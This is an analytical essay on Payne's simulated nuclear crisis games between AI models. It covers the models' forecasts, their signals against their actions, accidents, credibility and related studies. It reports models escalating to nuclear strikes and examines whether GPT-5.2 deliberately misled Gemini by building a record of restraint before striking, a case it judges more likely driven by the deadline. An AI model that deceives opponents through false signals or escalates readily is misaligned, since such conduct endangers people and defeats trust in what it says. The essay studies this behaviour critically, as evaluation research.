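All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides had been told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and an accident raised it to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, correctly argues that the game rewarded aggression and forced some of the jumps. The table counts GPT-5.2's accidents as all-out war, so accidents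 may also account for some of the figures at lower levels.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, which included signals and threats as well as actual use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports this figure as the response to nuclear use, but the rate after actual use was 14% by one of Payne's counts and 18% by another. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves, so it's unclear whether nuclear moves made any difference.

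### How good the forecasts were

Forecast errors are in points on the ladder.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

The uneven steps of the ladder make these averages hard to interpret. Every conventional option, from a formal protest to all-out war, lies between 3 and 100, while a single step near the top can be 125 points. The averages therefore depend mostly on nuclear moves. A model that forecast sanctions (30) when its rival launched a ground offensive (70) would still count as within 50 points.

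The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5.2 made about 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts in the quiet game against itself, where large errors were unlikely, so its average against rivals was probably worse. Payne links Claude's accuracy to its success, and the order in the table matches the number of wins against rivals (eight for Claude, six for GPT-5.2 and four for Gemini). But with only three models, the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six. Comparing the forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action, would also help in judging their accuracy.

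### Signals, actions and accidents

GPT-5.2's actions were within 50 points of its signals 75.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for Claude and 50.0% for Gemini. When GPT-5.2 departed from a signal, it more often did less than it had announced, while Claude more often did more. Claude matched its signals in 84% of actions below 200 points, but exceeded them in 70% of actions between 200 and 500 points and 60% of actions above 500. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust while the stakes were low.

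Some of these departures may have been accidents. Payne records one of GPT-5.2's accidents as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000, although the model had chosen 725. If he calculated the match rates from the same records, he counted accidents as deception. The tournament had 46 accidents, each of which added at least 50 points to the chosen action. The percentages imply roughly 105 actions that exceeded their signals by 50 points or more, so accidents could explain up to about four in ten of these cases.

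The rivals seem to have made a similar mistake. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed a "consistent escalation bias", treating a malfunction as a trait. No model told its opponent that an accident had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. An explanation from Claude might not have helped, though, because a player that had escalated on purpose could have offered the same excuse.

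### Does credibility speed up a conflict?

Payne argues that a reputation for keeping one's word can accelerate a conflict when both sides have it. Such a reputation should make a state better at deterring attacks, because its rivals believe its threats. But if each side believes the other is about to attack, waiting looks dangerous, and each has a reason to escalate first. Payne's evidence is the three games that models played against themselves.

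| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games don't support a general claim. The two pairs with high credibility played the shortest and the longest game, and the pair with low credibility made a nuclear move first. Each pair also played only once, and in a different scenario.

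The results better fit the narrower explanation that credibility makes a player's conduct easier to predict, so its effect on escalation depends on what that conduct is. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and practised it. Its opponents believed it and kept escalating, and it lost all four such games against rivals. Here, modelling the opponent accurately encouraged escalation because the rivals could see that escalating was safe.

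### Eighteen turns of restraint

One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows the danger of relying on such a forecast. The game was limited to 20 turns, and each side was told that defeat would destroy its government. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 spent the first 18 turns building a record of restraint, often signalling stronger action than it took. The paper prints the last three turns.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | What happened |
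|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175, moving nuclear weapons forward | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350, a nuclear threat | 80, a full-scale conventional assault | 80 |
| 19 | 725, an expanded nuclear campaign | 725 | 1000, after an accident |

"Restraint" is relative here. Gemini had written on turn 8 that the crisis had crossed the nuclear threshold, and GPT-5.2's mild action on turn 18 was still a full-scale assault.

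Before turn 19, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out. It forecast that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort (100) and reasoned that its own nuclear superiority would keep GPT-5.2 from going further. GPT-5.2 expected Gemini to expand its nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 was also behind on territory, with one turn left after this one. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as a "matching move" limited to military targets. The accident rule then raised the action by three steps to an attack on cities, and the game ended in Gemini's defeat. Gemini's forecast was 625 points below the action GPT-5.2 chose and 900 below the action that resulted.

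Neither side's forecasts prevented escalation. Gemini underestimated the force it would face and was unprepared, while GPT-5.2 predicted a nuclear attack and responded pre-emptively.

### When the past stops being a guide

Gemini's forecast was reasonable as an extrapolation. If an agent has seen no major nuclear strike in 18 turns, a common rule of thumb adds one imaginary turn with a strike and one without, which gives a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%, for turn 19. But this rule treats all turns alike, and a losing player has ten more turns to recover on turn 10 but only one on turn 19. Gemini could not have learned from the earlier turns what GPT-5.2 would do when it was losing and almost out of time.

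Cicero, the Diplomacy program, corrects for this kind of change by shifting its predictions towards moves that benefit the other player. If a strike would raise GPT-5.2's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, Cicero's formula with λ at 0.1 would raise the 5% forecast to about 51%. Such a forecast might have led Gemini to expect a strike, but it could also have given Gemini a reason to strike first.

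Claude, the best forecaster on average, made the same mistake on the turns that decided two games, and lost both. In a 12-turn game, it led by 3.98 after ten turns and needed 5 to win outright. It noted that desperation might make GPT-5.2 less restrained, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike (850) and won. In a 15-turn contest over minerals, Claude forecast another conventional assault on the last turn because GPT-5.2 had launched one on each of the previous five. GPT-5.2 instead used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

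### A plan or a deadline?

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. If it did, it chose its early moves to mislead Gemini. But a model that simply changed its behaviour near the deadline, without having planned to, would have produced the same record.

The deadline seems the more likely explanation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its places in games with a deadline, but in only one of six without. In its printed reasons for the strike, it cited the loss of territory, the approaching end and the attack it expected from Gemini, but not that Gemini would be off guard. In the minerals game, it likewise wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". And its signal on turn 19 was honest, although Gemini couldn't see it in time.

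Turn 18 fits either explanation. A player trying to look harmless would be unlikely to announce a nuclear threat, but one that keeps making empty threats may teach its rival to ignore them. Payne recorded the models' private reasoning on every turn, so searching the first 18 turns could show whether GPT-5.2 ever stated a plan. A more direct test would be to replay the game and tell GPT-5.2 before turn 19 that Gemini expected a nuclear strike. If the strike depended on surprise, GPT-5.2 should then be less likely to launch it.

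In either case, Gemini's loss isn't a measure of exploitability, because nobody trained GPT-5.2 to take advantage of Gemini's forecasts.

### The comparisons that are missing

Payne ran no games without forecasting, but the forecast reaches the decision step as text, so an experimenter could replace it to test its effect. Two copies of a model would be given the same position on the same turn, one with a forecast that the opponent will show restraint and the other with a forecast that it will attack. The experimenter would then compare their actions.

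Payne also tied the deadlines to particular scenarios. The games without a deadline concerned alliances and rising powers. In some of the games with a deadline, Payne told the players that striking first meant survival, and in others that "all options must be considered". Either this wording or the deadline could have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks the consistency across scenarios points to time pressure. An appendix reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced. That comparison would help separate the two explanations, but the paper's list of 21 games includes no such game.

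The number of games is small for so many combinations of model, role and scenario. Newer models have since replaced all three players and may behave differently.

### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's games followed two experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2, in simulations where the same model ran all eight "nation agents", according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Several of the models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were more aggressive than the experts, sensitive to how the scenario was framed and poor at representing different kinds of opponent. The last weakness is the most relevant to opponent modelling, and Payne's models did better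 on it, since they described their rivals in distinct and mostly accurate terms.

Two later articles disagree about why language models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training text. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

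In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the game. They ran a crisis between two nuclear powers in which the models set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. The two sides avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game led to nuclear use only when that side also received the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms.

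The training text presumably stayed the same when the objective changed between these games, so it can't explain the difference by itself. It may still determine what a model does once told to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its free choice of moves, and they say they don't know which mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying the two features separately. Running the game with and without a forecast as well would provide evidence about opponent modelling.

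### A trade war without a measure of retaliation

Tariffs offer another way to study escalation, because one country can respond to another's barrier with its own. In TradeWar, the six-country simulation by Kong and colleagues, countries can raise import barriers without anyone's consent, but the researchers don't count how often one barrier provokes another. The harshest barrier in their tests was a prohibitive tariff, which they had the software impose to see how the agents would cope.

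In a series of 20 games, only one side carried lessons from one game to the next. Its economic score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that started afresh each time reached 65.2. The opponent stayed the same throughout, so these figures measure the value of learning about an opponent that isn't learning in return. The simulation didn't test two long-term learners against each other.

Two such learners might well come into conflict. The agent lowers its trust in a partner when a signed deal delivers less than promised, even though the shortfall can occur because other countries ordered from the same limited supply. If both sides lost trust this way and raised barriers in response, they could start a trade war that neither intended, much as an accident could be mistaken for an attack in the nuclear games. To test this, researchers would need to let both sides remember earlier games, then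 compare how often a country raises a barrier after its partner has raised one with how often it does so otherwise.
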